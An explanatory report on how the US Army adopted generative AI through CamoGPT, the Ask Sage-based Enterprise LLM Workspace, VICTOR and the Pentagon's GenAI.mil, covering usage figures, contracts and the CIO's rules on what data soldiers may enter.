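# CamoGPT and the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace: how the US Army adopted generative AI

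## What is CamoGPT, and why did the Army build its own chatbot?

CamoGPT is a chatbot that the US Army built for its soldiers and civilian staff. A user types a request and gets a written reply, much as with ChatGPT. But CamoGPT runs on the military's own networks, so people can use it with official documents that they may not send to a public website. A small team at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C) built the chatbot and released it in spring 2024. The Army had set up AI2C in 2018 under Army Futures Command, which was then its modernization command. Two other services have since become available: the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which gives the Army access to commercial models, and GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon runs for all its personnel.

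### Language models and hallucinations

The replies come from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to answer written requests. *Army Intelligence*, an article in the Army's acquisition magazine, outlines how developers make one (Comanse, 2025). They first show the model a vast number of examples of ordinary language from the internet, and it learns how text tends to continue. They may then train it further on examples from a particular subject, a step called fine-tuning. Finally, people rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust it toward the answers people preferred.

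The model writes a likely continuation of the text it is given and has no store of checked facts, so its statements are often true but not always. When it has no good basis for an answer, it may still supply a regulation number or a date in the same fluent tone. Invented content that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Comanse notes that sites such as CamoGPT often carry a disclaimer about hallucinations, and advises readers to verify any fact that an AI gives them.

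Military leaders had this worry early on. Collen Roller built NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot at the Air Force Research Laboratory. At a conference in October 2024, he described senior leaders who looked at the technology and did not want to trust it (The Washington Times, 2024). He replied that most people used NIPRGPT for basic chores.

### Why soldiers could not simply use ChatGPT

Public ChatGPT runs on computers outside the military, so anything a soldier pastes into it leaves the government's systems. That is a problem even for documents that are not secret. Much of the Army's everyday paperwork is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government must by rule protect; personnel records are a common example. Three more terms come up whenever the Army discusses where a chatbot may run:

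- NIPRNet is the military's network for unclassified information.
- SIPRNet is its separate network for secret information.
- An Impact Level (IL) is the Pentagon's rating of what data a cloud service may hold. IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data, including CUI, and IL6 covers secret data.

The consumer version of ChatGPT has no such rating. The Pentagon didn't get a version that personnel can use with CUI until CamoGPT was more than two years old. Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, reported the launch of that version, ChatGPT Mil, on August 31, 2026.

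The gap was wider on the secret network, SIPRNet. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, spoke at the same October 2024 conference. She compared classified work to "working in a barren wasteland" because SIPRNet has no access to the open internet, according to TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches*. Her programmers wrote code on one computer and looked things up on another. Early in 2024 the command got a language model onto SIPRNet, and Moore counted coding among its most successful uses because programmers quickly notice when code does not work. According to The Washington Times, the command had taken NIPRGPT's code and moved it to the secret network. The Army was therefore one of several parts of the military putting chatbots on their own networks at about this time.

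Besides protecting its data, the Army wanted to learn what adopting the technology would involve. Col. Isaac Faber, AI2C's director, told the conference that the Army meant to "experiment a lot" to find out. TechTarget reports that the open questions were whether the technology was worth the money and what soldiers would do with it. CamoGPT also fits Faber's view of AI2C's job. He argued that academic AI researchers produce useful things without much interest in their practical applications, so someone inside the Defense Department has to turn that research into practical tools.

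The Army also had no service-wide alternative yet. An Army spokesperson later told DefenseScoop, for *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026), that CamoGPT began as an experiment and "gained traction in the absence of an enterprise AI platform solution".

### Borrowed models on Army servers

Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the project, told Comanse in 2025 that the team had eight people, all of whom wrote code: three active-duty service members (Doyle, a second data engineer and a data analyst), four contracted software developers and a contracted technical lead.

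The eight-person team is too small to train a large language model from scratch, so it hosts open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. "Our team does not train LLMs," Doyle said. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. The model then needs no connection to the company that made it, and the company sees none of the requests. The approach is practical for the Army because a team can copy an open model onto a server on a network with no internet connection.

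The drawback is that the models are general-purpose. Doyle thought a model made for the Army would handle Army acronyms much better and would base its recommendations on doctrine, the Army's official guidance on how it operates and fights. Other Army researchers had already made some progress toward such a model. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) presents TRACLM, a project that trained open models further on Army material. The researchers knew of no other attempt on that scale, and described AI2C's own training experiments as small, exploratory and unpublished.

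CamoGPT instead gives the model Army material through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), users upload single documents or whole collections, and the service passes their contents to the model as context. A typical RAG system cuts the documents into passages, searches for those that best match the user's question, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model itself does not change, so the system has to supply the relevant passages each time.

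This makes answers depend heavily on what someone has uploaded. The model can work from the wording of the relevant field manual if it is in the collection; otherwise, it relies on its general training. DefenseScoop mentions internal doctrine and training materials among the data behind CamoGPT's answers, and such collections would explain that.

CamoGPT also lacked current information. As of August 2025, it had no internet access, which Comanse attributed to its being a prototype. The team still wanted to connect it to the internet and make its answers accurate on current statistics and high-stakes matters. Comanse also writes that development will "ensure" minimal errors, but this is best read as a hope because the article gives no measurements.

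The range of functions grew over time. In October 2024 the U.S. Marine Corps, in *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024), told its own members that they could use CamoGPT at IL5 on the unclassified network and at IL6 on the secret one. It listed saved chats, folders, file upload, RAG and ready-made prompts for routine tasks. The suggested uses were modest: writing up awards, summarizing reports, drafting weekly situation reports from a list of points. The CDAO page, whose use of the name "Department of War" dates its current wording to September 2025 or later, adds three functions:

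- Colleagues can share a workspace with a common set of prompts and files.
- Users can upload a spreadsheet and ask for summaries, figures or charts in plain language.
- Users can define tools, meaning other programs that the model can call on to carry out a task.

The same page rates CamoGPT at technology readiness level 4. On the Pentagon's nine-step scale of technological maturity, this means roughly that the basic components work together in a laboratory. CDAO calls the application "an experiment only" and limits its authorization on the unclassified network to research, development, experimentation and related support.

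*Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025), an article from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, describes CamoGPT differently, as a machine learning platform for maintenance, logistics and supply chains, and presents NIPRGPT as the language tool. This looks like a mistake, because the Marine Corps had described CamoGPT as a chat application five months earlier, and the article's own advice on wording prompts for both tools makes sense only if both are chatbots.

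### How many people used it, and for what

Sources disagree slightly on when CamoGPT began. Comanse dates the start of development to autumn 2023 and the first deployment to spring 2024, while DefenseScoop reports that AI2C started prototyping in 2024. Comanse is probably counting from when the team began work, and DefenseScoop from when there was something to try out.

The published user figures count different things, too:

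- In October 2024, about 10,000 members of the Army were using CamoGPT, according to TechTarget.
- In August 2025 Comanse gave 75,000 users. This is most likely a running total of people with accounts, though the article does not define it.
- In January 2026 DefenseScoop reported "thousands" of users a day.

The first two figures suggest fast growth, up to about sevenfold in ten months, if they measure the same thing. The total of 75,000 doesn't measure regular use, though. If "thousands" in the third figure means fewer than 10,000, at most about one in eight of those people used the tool on a given day. That is still a lot of people for a laboratory-stage prototype with a team of eight.

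In May 2025 the 41st Field Artillery Brigade, based in Germany, tried CamoGPT on a task far beyond award citations, using it on SIPRNet to help plan artillery and missile strikes during a five-day training cycle. According to *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo*, by Maxwell, Roger and Davis, planners gave the chatbot plain text and structured documents containing the expected layout of enemy forces, a list of priority targets, surveillance coverage, ammunition forecasts and friendly troops' movement plans. They then compared its courses of action, or alternative plans, with ones that human planners had drawn up for the same problem.

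CamoGPT produced workable plans in under five minutes, each with prioritized targets, a firing sequence and a resupply forecast. It also identified surveillance gaps and sequencing flaws that a hurried staff might miss. The human plans were better on deception, coordination with maneuvering troops and context. CamoGPT could not analyze terrain or interpret the commander's intent, and it did poorly with badly structured inputs. These findings are the judgment of officers close to the trial (Maxwell commanded the brigade) and rest on one exercise. They do show that a unit could use a general open model on the secret network to produce something its planners found useful as a first draft. The brigade's corps planned a second round in October 2025, with electronic warfare and other nonlethal means added.

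### From hoped-for program to test bed

In the summer of 2025, Doyle's team hoped to turn CamoGPT into a program of record, the Pentagon's term for an approved program with its own place in the budget. The team also hoped to do more work on a model specific to the Army.

By January 2026, the Army was calling CamoGPT a research and development capability. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it had returned to that role when the Army released its Enterprise LLM Workspace, and that the Army now used it to test "agentic AI". An AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and operates other programs, while a plain chatbot only writes replies. Successful experiments would move to the systems soldiers use for actual work.

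The timing is a little odd, because the Workspace launched in May 2025, and three months later the Army's magazine was still reporting that the team hoped for a program of record. The interview may have taken place well before the article was published, or the decision may have taken longer than the spokesperson's summary suggests.

The Army kept CamoGPT running after GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, while the Air Force announced that it would phase out NIPRGPT and the Marine Corps began to move away from its older tools. Col. Dave Butler, another Army spokesperson, said lessons from CamoGPT and similar platforms were helping to improve GenAI.mil.

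The Army merged Futures Command with its training command to form a new Transformation and Training Command, according to the Signal Corps magazine Army Communicator, but AI2C kept working under its own name. The second ambition produced a result on August 18, 2026, when AI2C and a company called EdgeRunner AI announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model for the Army. EdgeRunner had fine-tuned it on Army data, some of it from CamoGPT. The model can run on local machines with no network connection, so a unit in the field would not need a cloud service or a budget for metered use.

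*EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, published by IC News, reports the company's claim that error rates were up to 37% lower on six new tests of Army-specific tasks. The partners created the tests themselves, and 37% is the best case, so the figure is weak evidence of how much better the model would perform when soldiers use it. The announcement also doesn't specify whether the data from CamoGPT was documents, users' chats or something else. Still, it describes CamoGPT as a source of material for training other models, a role nobody had mentioned in 2024.

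### VICTOR

The Army has also been building VICTOR, which combines a discussion forum with a chatbot called VictorBot. According to NDTV's summary of a Wired report, soldiers can ask the bot how to set up equipment or plan a mission, and it answers with links to relevant posts by other service members. In *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026), Semafor called VICTOR a rare case of the military building its own AI tools, but CamoGPT and NIPRGPT both came first.

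VICTOR addresses a narrower problem than CamoGPT. The Army collects many lessons from exercises and wars, but soldiers have trouble finding them because they are stored in separate systems. The U.S. Army Combined Arms Command says in *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) that the platform will connect those systems without replacing them and give a single answer drawn from several of them. It is meant mainly for phones. The Army collects the documents for VICTOR, whereas CamoGPT users supply their own.

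The Army has a lot of data to load. Alex Miller, its chief technology officer, spoke of more than 500 data sources, according to NDTV. By August 2026, Paul Reese, an official at the Combined Arms Center, counted over 1,600 databases, including doctrine, training programs and units' after-action reviews. He said the Army was only then starting to load them, according to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026). Reese also expected VICTOR to tailor its advice to a soldier's location and to identify where a large share of the force was departing from doctrine, which might mean the doctrine needed changing.

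Press accounts say that the Army "trained" VictorBot on this material, but the loaded databases and links to posts suggest that it relies heavily on retrieval, as CamoGPT does. Miller described citing reliable sources as a way to reduce errors. It should help with hallucinations, at least when the soldier has time to follow the link.

The Combined Arms Command opened VICTOR to a first group of soldiers and civilians in August 2026 and aimed to launch it to the whole force that autumn. Reese said the release would begin in October. No public report up to early December confirms that it did.

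When news of VictorBot came out in April, some experts also worried that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, could be dangerous in combat, Semafor reports. Sycophancy comes at least partly from training on human ratings, since people often prefer answers that support what they already think. Links to sources help less with this problem than with hallucinations. If an officer asks VictorBot to confirm a bad plan, it could cite real posts by soldiers that support the plan and leave out those that contradict it.

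## How did Ask Sage become the Army-wide service, and who uses it?

While AI2C worked on CamoGPT, the Army's chief information officer (CIO), Leonel Garciga, backed a commercial alternative called Ask Sage. It gives government users one secured interface to models from many developers. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, founded the company, which is also called Ask Sage. The product had 400 Army accounts in September 2024 and became an Army-wide service, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, in May 2025. Seven months later the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which does much of the same work.

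### From 400 accounts to the whole Army

Ask Sage (2024) announced the first deployment on September 10, 2024. The platform ran on cARMY, the Army's cloud, at Impact Level 5, so people could use it with controlled unclassified information. The company called the Army the first military service to attempt an AI transformation "of this scale", which is hard to reconcile with the deployment's 400 accounts. CamoGPT had about 10,000 Army users a month later, and the Air Force's NIPRGPT had been open since June.

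Ask Sage's main novelty was offering soldiers OpenAI's models, through Microsoft's government cloud, alongside open models like CamoGPT's. Account holders could therefore use the technology behind ChatGPT on CUI almost two years before ChatGPT Mil became available.

At a conference that summer, Garciga said companies were being pragmatic and admitting that their tools were not "a 100% solution" but might give "some lift". He saw wider access as the next stage.

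The Army's Project Athena studied potential uses and misuses of generative AI in back-office work, such as summarizing the dense documents behind contracts and policies. The Workspace grew out of that project, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion*.

The Army announced the Workspace on May 15, 2025. In June the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, gave Ask Sage another $10 million to open the service to more of the military for a year. The new users were the Joint Staff, the office of the Secretary of Defense, and the 11 combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run military operations around the world.

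### What a user gets

Soldiers and civilian employees register with a common access card, the chip ID card they also use to log in to government computers, and don't have to install anything. They can then choose among models including OpenAI's, Google's Gemini, the French company Mistral's, and several open models.

That list comes from the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), which the Workspace wrote from the Army's prompts, and the list shows signs of this. It includes "LLM3A.3.3", probably a garbled version of Meta's Llama 3.3, and mixes models with Amazon's Bedrock, a service that hosts other companies' models.

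The menu had grown to more than 23 models by January 2026, an Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop. Chaillan argues for a long menu on the grounds that you shouldn't "put all your eggs in one basket". His company can add better models as they appear without changing the interface users know.

Much of the Workspace's value depends on what data people can reach through it. Garciga told SIGNAL Media for *Army's New AI/LLM Tools Boost Productivity* (2025) that several commands kept asking for the same contracting data, so the Army had Army Contracting Command, which owns the data, prepare it once and open it to all of them. This is office work, like nearly every other use of the Workspace that officials have described, though the magazine presents it as a use in combat. Garciga was concerned about cost, because without a known owner for each data set, commands across the Army would pay to store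 copies of it.

### Who pays, and how much

The first 30 days are free. After that, the user's organization has to provide tokens, the small units of text by which providers bill for using a language model. Both the request and the reply use tokens, so a question about a long regulation costs far more than a request for a two-line email. Garciga's office bought a limited number of tokens to hand out. Organizations that need more buy them under the Army's contract with Ask Sage.

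That contract has a five-year ordering period and a ceiling of $49 million. It is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which lets the Army order as much as it wants on agreed terms, up to the ceiling. The $49 million is therefore a maximum, although press coverage often gives it as the size of the deal. The Army has not published what it has spent.

*Form 10-Q* (2026), the second-quarter investor report from Ask Sage's current owner, BigBear.ai, gives Ask Sage's revenue from all customers as $12.2 million in the first half of 2026. If the $10 million from CDAO accrued evenly over its year, it accounted for about $5 million of that revenue, leaving roughly $7 million from the Army and all other customers combined.

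Spread evenly over five years, the $49 million ceiling comes to $4.9 million per half-year. The Army could have been spending at about that rate, which would use up the contract, or at a small fraction of it. These estimates are also of revenue, and customers may pay well before the company counts the money as revenue. Ask Sage owed its customers $11.6 million of prepaid service when BigBear.ai bought it.

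### Garciga's case for buying

Garciga thought the military was wasting effort by building its own office chatbots. "Everybody was doing a science project," he said in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense. His office had reviewed those research efforts, decided that companies already sold the same thing, and upset people by telling them so. "We shouldn't be trying to replicate what the commercial space is doing," he said. He also expected commercial tools to reach more people sooner.

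CamoGPT is a fair example of his point, since its small team had to write its own software for chats, folders and file uploads, which companies already sold. But Garciga limited the argument to back-office work. He and other officials have often said that targeting and battle planning are different because there is no equivalent product on the civilian market.

The Army's decision to keep CamoGPT as a test bed for AI agents fits with this. A team that controls its own software can try things a vendor does not offer yet, and a failed experiment does not take down a service the whole Army uses.

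In August 2025, Garciga was still working through several difficulties with buying generative AI. He told SIGNAL Media that the Army needed industry's help with contract wording and with service-level agreements, which are a vendor's binding promises about performance. It was also unclear whether vendors should bring their models to a platform the Army had bought, or run the platform themselves and sell the Army access. Some companies that already held Army data on their platforms were asking to run their own models on that data.

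### How many people use the Workspace?

The only published figure for the Workspace alone comes from Garciga, who said in June 2025 that it had gone from "about zero" users to about 19,000 in less than 45 days. That is up from 400 accounts the previous September, but still only about 2% of the Army, which has more than 900,000 soldiers including the National Guard and the Reserve.

The count of 19,000 is hard to interpret because it was taken within 45 days of launch and the service came with a 30-day free trial, so most of those users had probably not yet needed their organization to pay. Breaking Defense gave the same caution at the time. The Army has not released a count of active users or said how many stayed once their units had to pay for tokens.

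The larger number often cited alongside the Workspace is Ask Sage's total user count. *BigBear.ai Finalizes $250M Acquisition of Ask Sage*, the press release announcing the completed purchase, put it at more than 100,000 across 16,000 government teams and hundreds of commercial organizations. That total doesn't show how many of the users were in the Army.

The company's figures are also not very consistent. In September 2024 Ask Sage had claimed 14,000 government teams and 2,500 companies. Either it lost most of its commercial customers over the next 15 months while gaining government ones, or, as seems more likely, it changed what it counts as a customer.

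### GenAI.mil

On December 9, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, an AI platform for everyone in the department, including contractors. It launched with Google's Gemini and was cleared for CUI. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) quotes his instruction that AI should be in everyone's "battle rhythm every single day".

The launch was so sudden that some personnel wondered whether the invitation was a cybersecurity test, according to an account published by Joint Base San Antonio. Posters around the Pentagon and an email from Hegseth showed them it was real. The platform was on everyone's desktop from the start, and units apparently did not have to buy tokens.

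DefenseScoop reported in *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* that five of the six military branches, including the Army, had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform by early February 2026. But the Army said it would keep its older tools.

Grok, first developed by Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on August 31. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude, but the company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be allowed any lawful use, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and ordered its personnel to remove the company's products from national security systems. A district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August,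 but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

Officials have given many user figures for GenAI.mil, and the figures do not all agree:

- In February 2026 the Pentagon counted more than a million unique users.
- On June 12 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", as DefenseScoop (2026) reported.
- Later that month the Department of War (2026) put the number who had ever used the platform at over 1.6 million, with tens of millions of prompts in six months.
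- On July 2 the total was almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.
- On September 22 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it and about half a million did so nearly every day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported his remarks.
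- Two days later came Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026), which attributes that number to a top defense official.

Michael's claim of 1.6 million daily users is almost certainly wrong. Fewer than 100 million prompts were sent in six months, which would be at most about 60 per person, or two or three a week. Mazol's figure of half a million regular users fits the prompt count much better. Michael probably counted everyone who had ever logged in as a daily user.

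The September figures also conflict, because the weekly figure is higher than the total number of people who had ever used the platform. Mazol's total had barely changed since early July, so he may have been quoting an old one. Or the weekly figure may count something other than individual people, such as visits.

Officials' baseline is also doubtful. Michael said there were 80,000 AI users in December 2025, while Mazol gave about the same number for the start of the second Trump administration, 11 months earlier. CamoGPT alone had a reported 75,000 users by August 2025, and Ask Sage had over 100,000 by the time of its sale. The 80,000 figure may exclude several existing tools, or it may include only regular users. If it includes only regular users, it should be compared with the half a million regular users in September 2026, which is still a sixfold rise.

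None of these totals separates the Army from the other services. Col. Dave Butler, an Army spokesperson, told DefenseScoop in January that the whole Army had access and was using it "every day". By July a Pentagon GenAI.mil task force was helping the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps streamline their work, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). Some GenAI.mil users must have come from the Workspace, but the number is not public.

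### What does the Workspace still offer?

Garciga argued that the Army shouldn't build what companies sell. With GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform, similar reasoning could be used against Ask Sage, since Google and OpenAI will sell to the Pentagon without a middleman. The Workspace needs to offer something that GenAI.mil lacks, and there are a few possibilities.

One difference between the Workspace and GenAI.mil is the choice of models. GenAI.mil has three model families, while the Workspace had at least 23 models in January. That count predates the Pentagon's order against Anthropic, so any Claude models it included would have had to be removed. The wider choice hardly matters for drafting a memo, which any leading model can do. It is more useful to a team that is building software and wants a small, cheap model for a repetitive job.

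Chaillan thinks the bigger difference is in how the models work together. In February 2026 he complained on LinkedIn that GenAI.mil's users would have to "start from scratch every time they switch models", and called the Pentagon's approach "stupid, wasteful and moronic". *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*, by Koppelman and Spendley, quotes both remarks. Each side had money at stake, because an investment firm affiliated with the piece's publisher was betting against BigBear.ai's shares at the time, and Chaillan had just sold his company to BigBear.ai. His complaint about switching is reasonable for people who compare models' answers. But Gemini was still the only model on GenAI.mil when he wrote, so he was probably judging the Pentagon's plans more than anything soldiers had used.

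The Workspace's strongest advantage over GenAI.mil may be secret work. All three model families on GenAI.mil are cleared for IL5, and in September 2026 Mazol still described secret and top-secret versions as yet to come. Ask Sage already advertised IL6 and top-secret authorization in June 2025, and the Army promised in its launch notice that the Workspace would be on SIPRNet by the end of May 2025. No later Army statement confirms that it arrived on time. If it did, the advantage will last only until the Pentagon moves GenAI.mil onto the secret network.

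The Workspace's price is a disadvantage because a unit that has GenAI.mil on every desktop has little reason to spend its own budget on tokens for routine writing. The Pentagon still pays when the unit uses GenAI.mil instead. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares" him because there isn't enough computing capacity, according to Harper. He wants the department to match the size of the model to the task, and billing by the token gives users' organizations a reason to do that.

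### BigBear.ai and the Workspace in late 2026

BigBear.ai, a defense contractor listed on the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to buy Ask Sage on November 10, 2025, 29 days before GenAI.mil opened, and completed the purchase on December 31. The advertised price was $250 million in cash. The *Form 10-Q* lists a final total of $272.1 million. Ask Sage had $33.4 million in cash, so the net cost was about $239 million.

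The same filing estimates what BigBear.ai's 2025 revenue would have been if it had already owned Ask Sage. Subtracting BigBear.ai's actual revenue leaves about $1.7 million for Ask Sage in the second quarter of 2025, when the Workspace launched. Ask Sage's revenue had more than tripled to $6.1 million by the second quarter of 2026, but it was unchanged from the previous quarter. That would be consistent with GenAI.mil taking the new users, but two quarters are limited evidence, and the filing doesn't separate the Army's orders from those of other customers. The filing also mentions lower volume on Army programs, but that refers to BigBear.ai's older business.

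Some parts of the Army were still buying generative AI from BigBear.ai in early 2026. Quartz lists the Army Intelligence and Security Command among the customers of the company's generative AI business, along with NASA and the Naval Research Laboratory. An intelligence command does much of its work on classified networks, where GenAI.mil was not yet available.

In July 2026 BigBear.ai dropped the Ask Sage name for Pentagon customers and put its own name on the redesigned platform, according to ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Retires Ask Sage Brand, Rolls Out Air-Gapped GenAI for DOW*. The company may have planned this from the start, since it gave the acquired trade name a useful life of one year in its accounts. Two other changes look like responses to GenAI.mil. BigBear.ai began selling a device that runs models locally, with no outside connection, for work up to the top-secret level. It also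 announced that agencies could soon license the platform alone and connect models bought elsewhere, so a customer with its own deal with a model developer would no longer pay BigBear.ai for tokens.

Ask Sage's owner, BigBear.ai, has weak finances. Scott (2026) reported in *BigBear.ai (NYSE: BBAI) Posts $100 Million Operating Loss* that revenue rose 31% in the third quarter of 2026, while the operating loss was nearly $100 million, more than three times the previous quarter's loss.

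In its last clear public statement on the Workspace, in January 2026, the Army said it had no plans to cut off access. No closure had been announced by early December. The contract lets the Army keep ordering until about 2030 but requires it to buy only a guaranteed minimum.

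## What may soldiers put into these tools, and who answers for the output?

Soldiers may enter only information that a tool's security approval covers, and they answer for what they do with the output. Leonel Garciga, the Army CIO, set out the Army's rules in two memoranda, one from June 2024 on generative AI in general and one from 2025 on records, privacy and public access. Neither lists what soldiers may upload, which depends on the tool. The published rules for each tool have gaps, especially on personal information.

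### The 2024 memorandum

Garciga signed the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* on June 27, 2024, when CamoGPT was a few months old. The guidance applies to Army headquarters and commands, the National Guard and the Reserve.

Most of the memorandum is advice. Nearly every instruction uses "should", and "must" appears only once, in a background passage on the need to review what the tools produce. The binding obligations come from earlier rules on classified information, CUI and cybersecurity, which prohibit, for example, pasting a secret document into a public chatbot.

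Users have "sole responsibility" for what they enter and for accepting the output. Garciga also wrote that they are "not inherently responsible" for a tool's output, probably meaning that a soldier is not at fault for a made-up regulation in a model's output, but is at fault for sending out a memo that cites it. Users are responsible for any product or decision that AI helped with, and they should "distrust and verify all outputs" first. The U.S. Marine Corps likewise made its members responsible for "sufficient human review" when it offered them CamoGPT. Garciga created no new penalties; existing policy covers misuse. Users should expect no privacy in what they type.

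Users should also label any document that includes AI output, even in part, and use their judgment on whether to add a citation. Taken literally, the labeling advice covers an email in which a chatbot tidied up one paragraph. The U.S. Army followed this advice in its launch notice for the Workspace, crediting the platform in the headline with writing the notice.

Garciga discouraged commands from banning generative AI and asked them to weigh its benefits against its risks. He also said they should enter their AI tools, including AI embedded in other software, in the Army's register of technology investments.

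Commands face a stricter procedure if someone wants to build or retrain a model with government data on a commercial network. They should first get the Army CIO's approval, and the request should cover five things:

- what the tool does and who will run and use it
- which data it will use, and how
- how it will connect to existing systems
- any outside companies or services it depends on
- how the command will protect the data

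The wording is again "should", but such a detailed procedure would make little sense if commands could skip it. Separately, the official in charge of a set of data must approve its release before anyone uses it outside the military's networks.

Developers should test a tool in a controlled environment. Garciga pointed out that generative AI is non-deterministic, meaning the same prompt can produce different replies, so one successful test proves little. Developers should also document the source and version of their training data before they train or fine-tune a model. This mattered little for CamoGPT while it ran other developers' models unchanged, but it became relevant in 2026, when AI2C helped produce a fine-tuned model, EdgeRunner-Camo. The firmest rule for developers comes from the Pentagon's cybersecurity policy, which requires an authorizing official, the person who formally accepts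 a system's security risks, to approve a tool on the military's network before it uses government data for training.

The memorandum stays in force until the Army replaces it, cancels it or writes it into a regulation. Garciga's office was supposed to review it by October 1 each year, but no replacement had appeared publicly by early December 2026. *Army CIO Leonel Garciga Releases Policy Guidance for Generative AI Software* (Cooper, 2024) can suggest otherwise because its page now displays a date of January 8, 2026, but it calls Garciga a 2024 award winner and its description matches the 2024 text.

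### Prompts as official records

Garciga's second memorandum, the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), is much firmer and uses "must" throughout. It assigns most of the work to system and application owners, who must capture prompts, replies, revisions and feedback, decide which of these are official records, document their reasons, and follow the Army's retention schedules.

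One passage requires owners to retain "all user interactions" as official records, while a later one requires them to identify which parts qualify. These requirements are consistent if owners save everything first and sort it afterwards. A series of prompts that an officer used to draft a policy could be worth keeping for a long time because it may show how the policy came about, while a request to shorten an email probably isn't.

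Relying on users to preserve their own chats would be risky. The Air Force gave NIPRGPT's users only three weeks to move to GenAI.mil, according to Koppelman and Spendley, and a busy person could easily lose many months of saved chats.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets the public request government records, including prompts and replies that qualify as records. System owners must therefore be able to find these and provide them on request, subject to FOIA's usual exemptions, such as those for classified information and personal privacy.

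Personnel must follow existing privacy law, collect as little personal data as possible, and avoid prompts that draw out sensitive information. Garciga wrote that they must also "develop awareness" of responsible use, but he did not add an AI course to the Army's mandatory annual training, which covers subjects such as information security and records management.

Garciga had signed this memorandum by July 2025, although the exact day is unclear. In an interview that month for Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI*, he said he had "just signed" the policy. Edwards (2025) calls it "the Aug. 26 memo" in *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA*, so August 26 is most likely the day the Army published it.

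### What each tool may hold

A chatbot needs an authority to operate, which an authorizing official grants after a security review. The approval comes with an Impact Level, which limits how sensitive the data can be. IL5 allows data up to controlled unclassified information (CUI), and IL6 allows data up to secret.

A tool's owner may still exclude some data that the tool's security rating allows. NIPRGPT had an IL5 rating and could hold CUI, but the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) bars personal information, health information and export-controlled data. Personnel files are CUI, so a soldier who knew only that NIPRGPT accepted CUI could have uploaded one by mistake.

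The public rules on putting personal information into the Army's own tools are patchy, and the best evidence comes from other services. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* permits CUI in CamoGPT and lists personal information only for a Department of Homeland Security chatbot. A reference page for Marines, the Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, permits 36 categories of personal information on GenAI.mil but no health information. This rule probably applies to soldiers too, because the page defers to the platform's current authorization on which data types are allowed.

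The table combines these rules, the CamoGPT ratings from CDAO and the Marine Corps, the Army's launch notice for the Workspace, and the GenAI.mil clearances that Vincent reported.

| Tool | CUI | Secret data | Personal information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CamoGPT | Yes (IL5), for research and experiments | Yes (IL6), on SIPRNet | Not listed in the Coast Guard's guide |
| The Workspace | Yes (IL5) | Planned for May 2025, arrival unconfirmed | No published rule |
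| GenAI.mil | Yes (IL5) | No, as of September 2026 | 36 categories under the Marine Corps rule, excluding health information |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* describes GenAI.mil as the military's only approved AI platform. That was not true of the Army, which had told DefenseScoop it was keeping its older tools.

### A regulation, a personnel file and a secret plan

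Suppose a staff officer wants help with three documents: a published Army regulation, a soldier's personnel file and a secret operations plan.

The regulation is public, so its text can go into any of the three tools. Garciga's 2024 memorandum does not rule out using a public chatbot, as long as the officer follows existing security rules. The risk is in the officer's question, because asking which leave rules apply to a unit that deploys on a certain date reveals the date.

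The personnel file is CUI and full of personal information, so it can't go into a public chatbot. CamoGPT is also a poor choice, because its authorization on the unclassified network is for research and experiments. GenAI.mil is the best-documented option, provided the officer first removes any medical pages and checks that the rest falls within the permitted categories. The Workspace may also be suitable, since its approval covers CUI, but it has no published rule on personal information, so the officer would have to ask. With any of these tools, the officer should enter only what the task needs, which for an award citation includes the soldier's duties and achievements but not a Social Security number.

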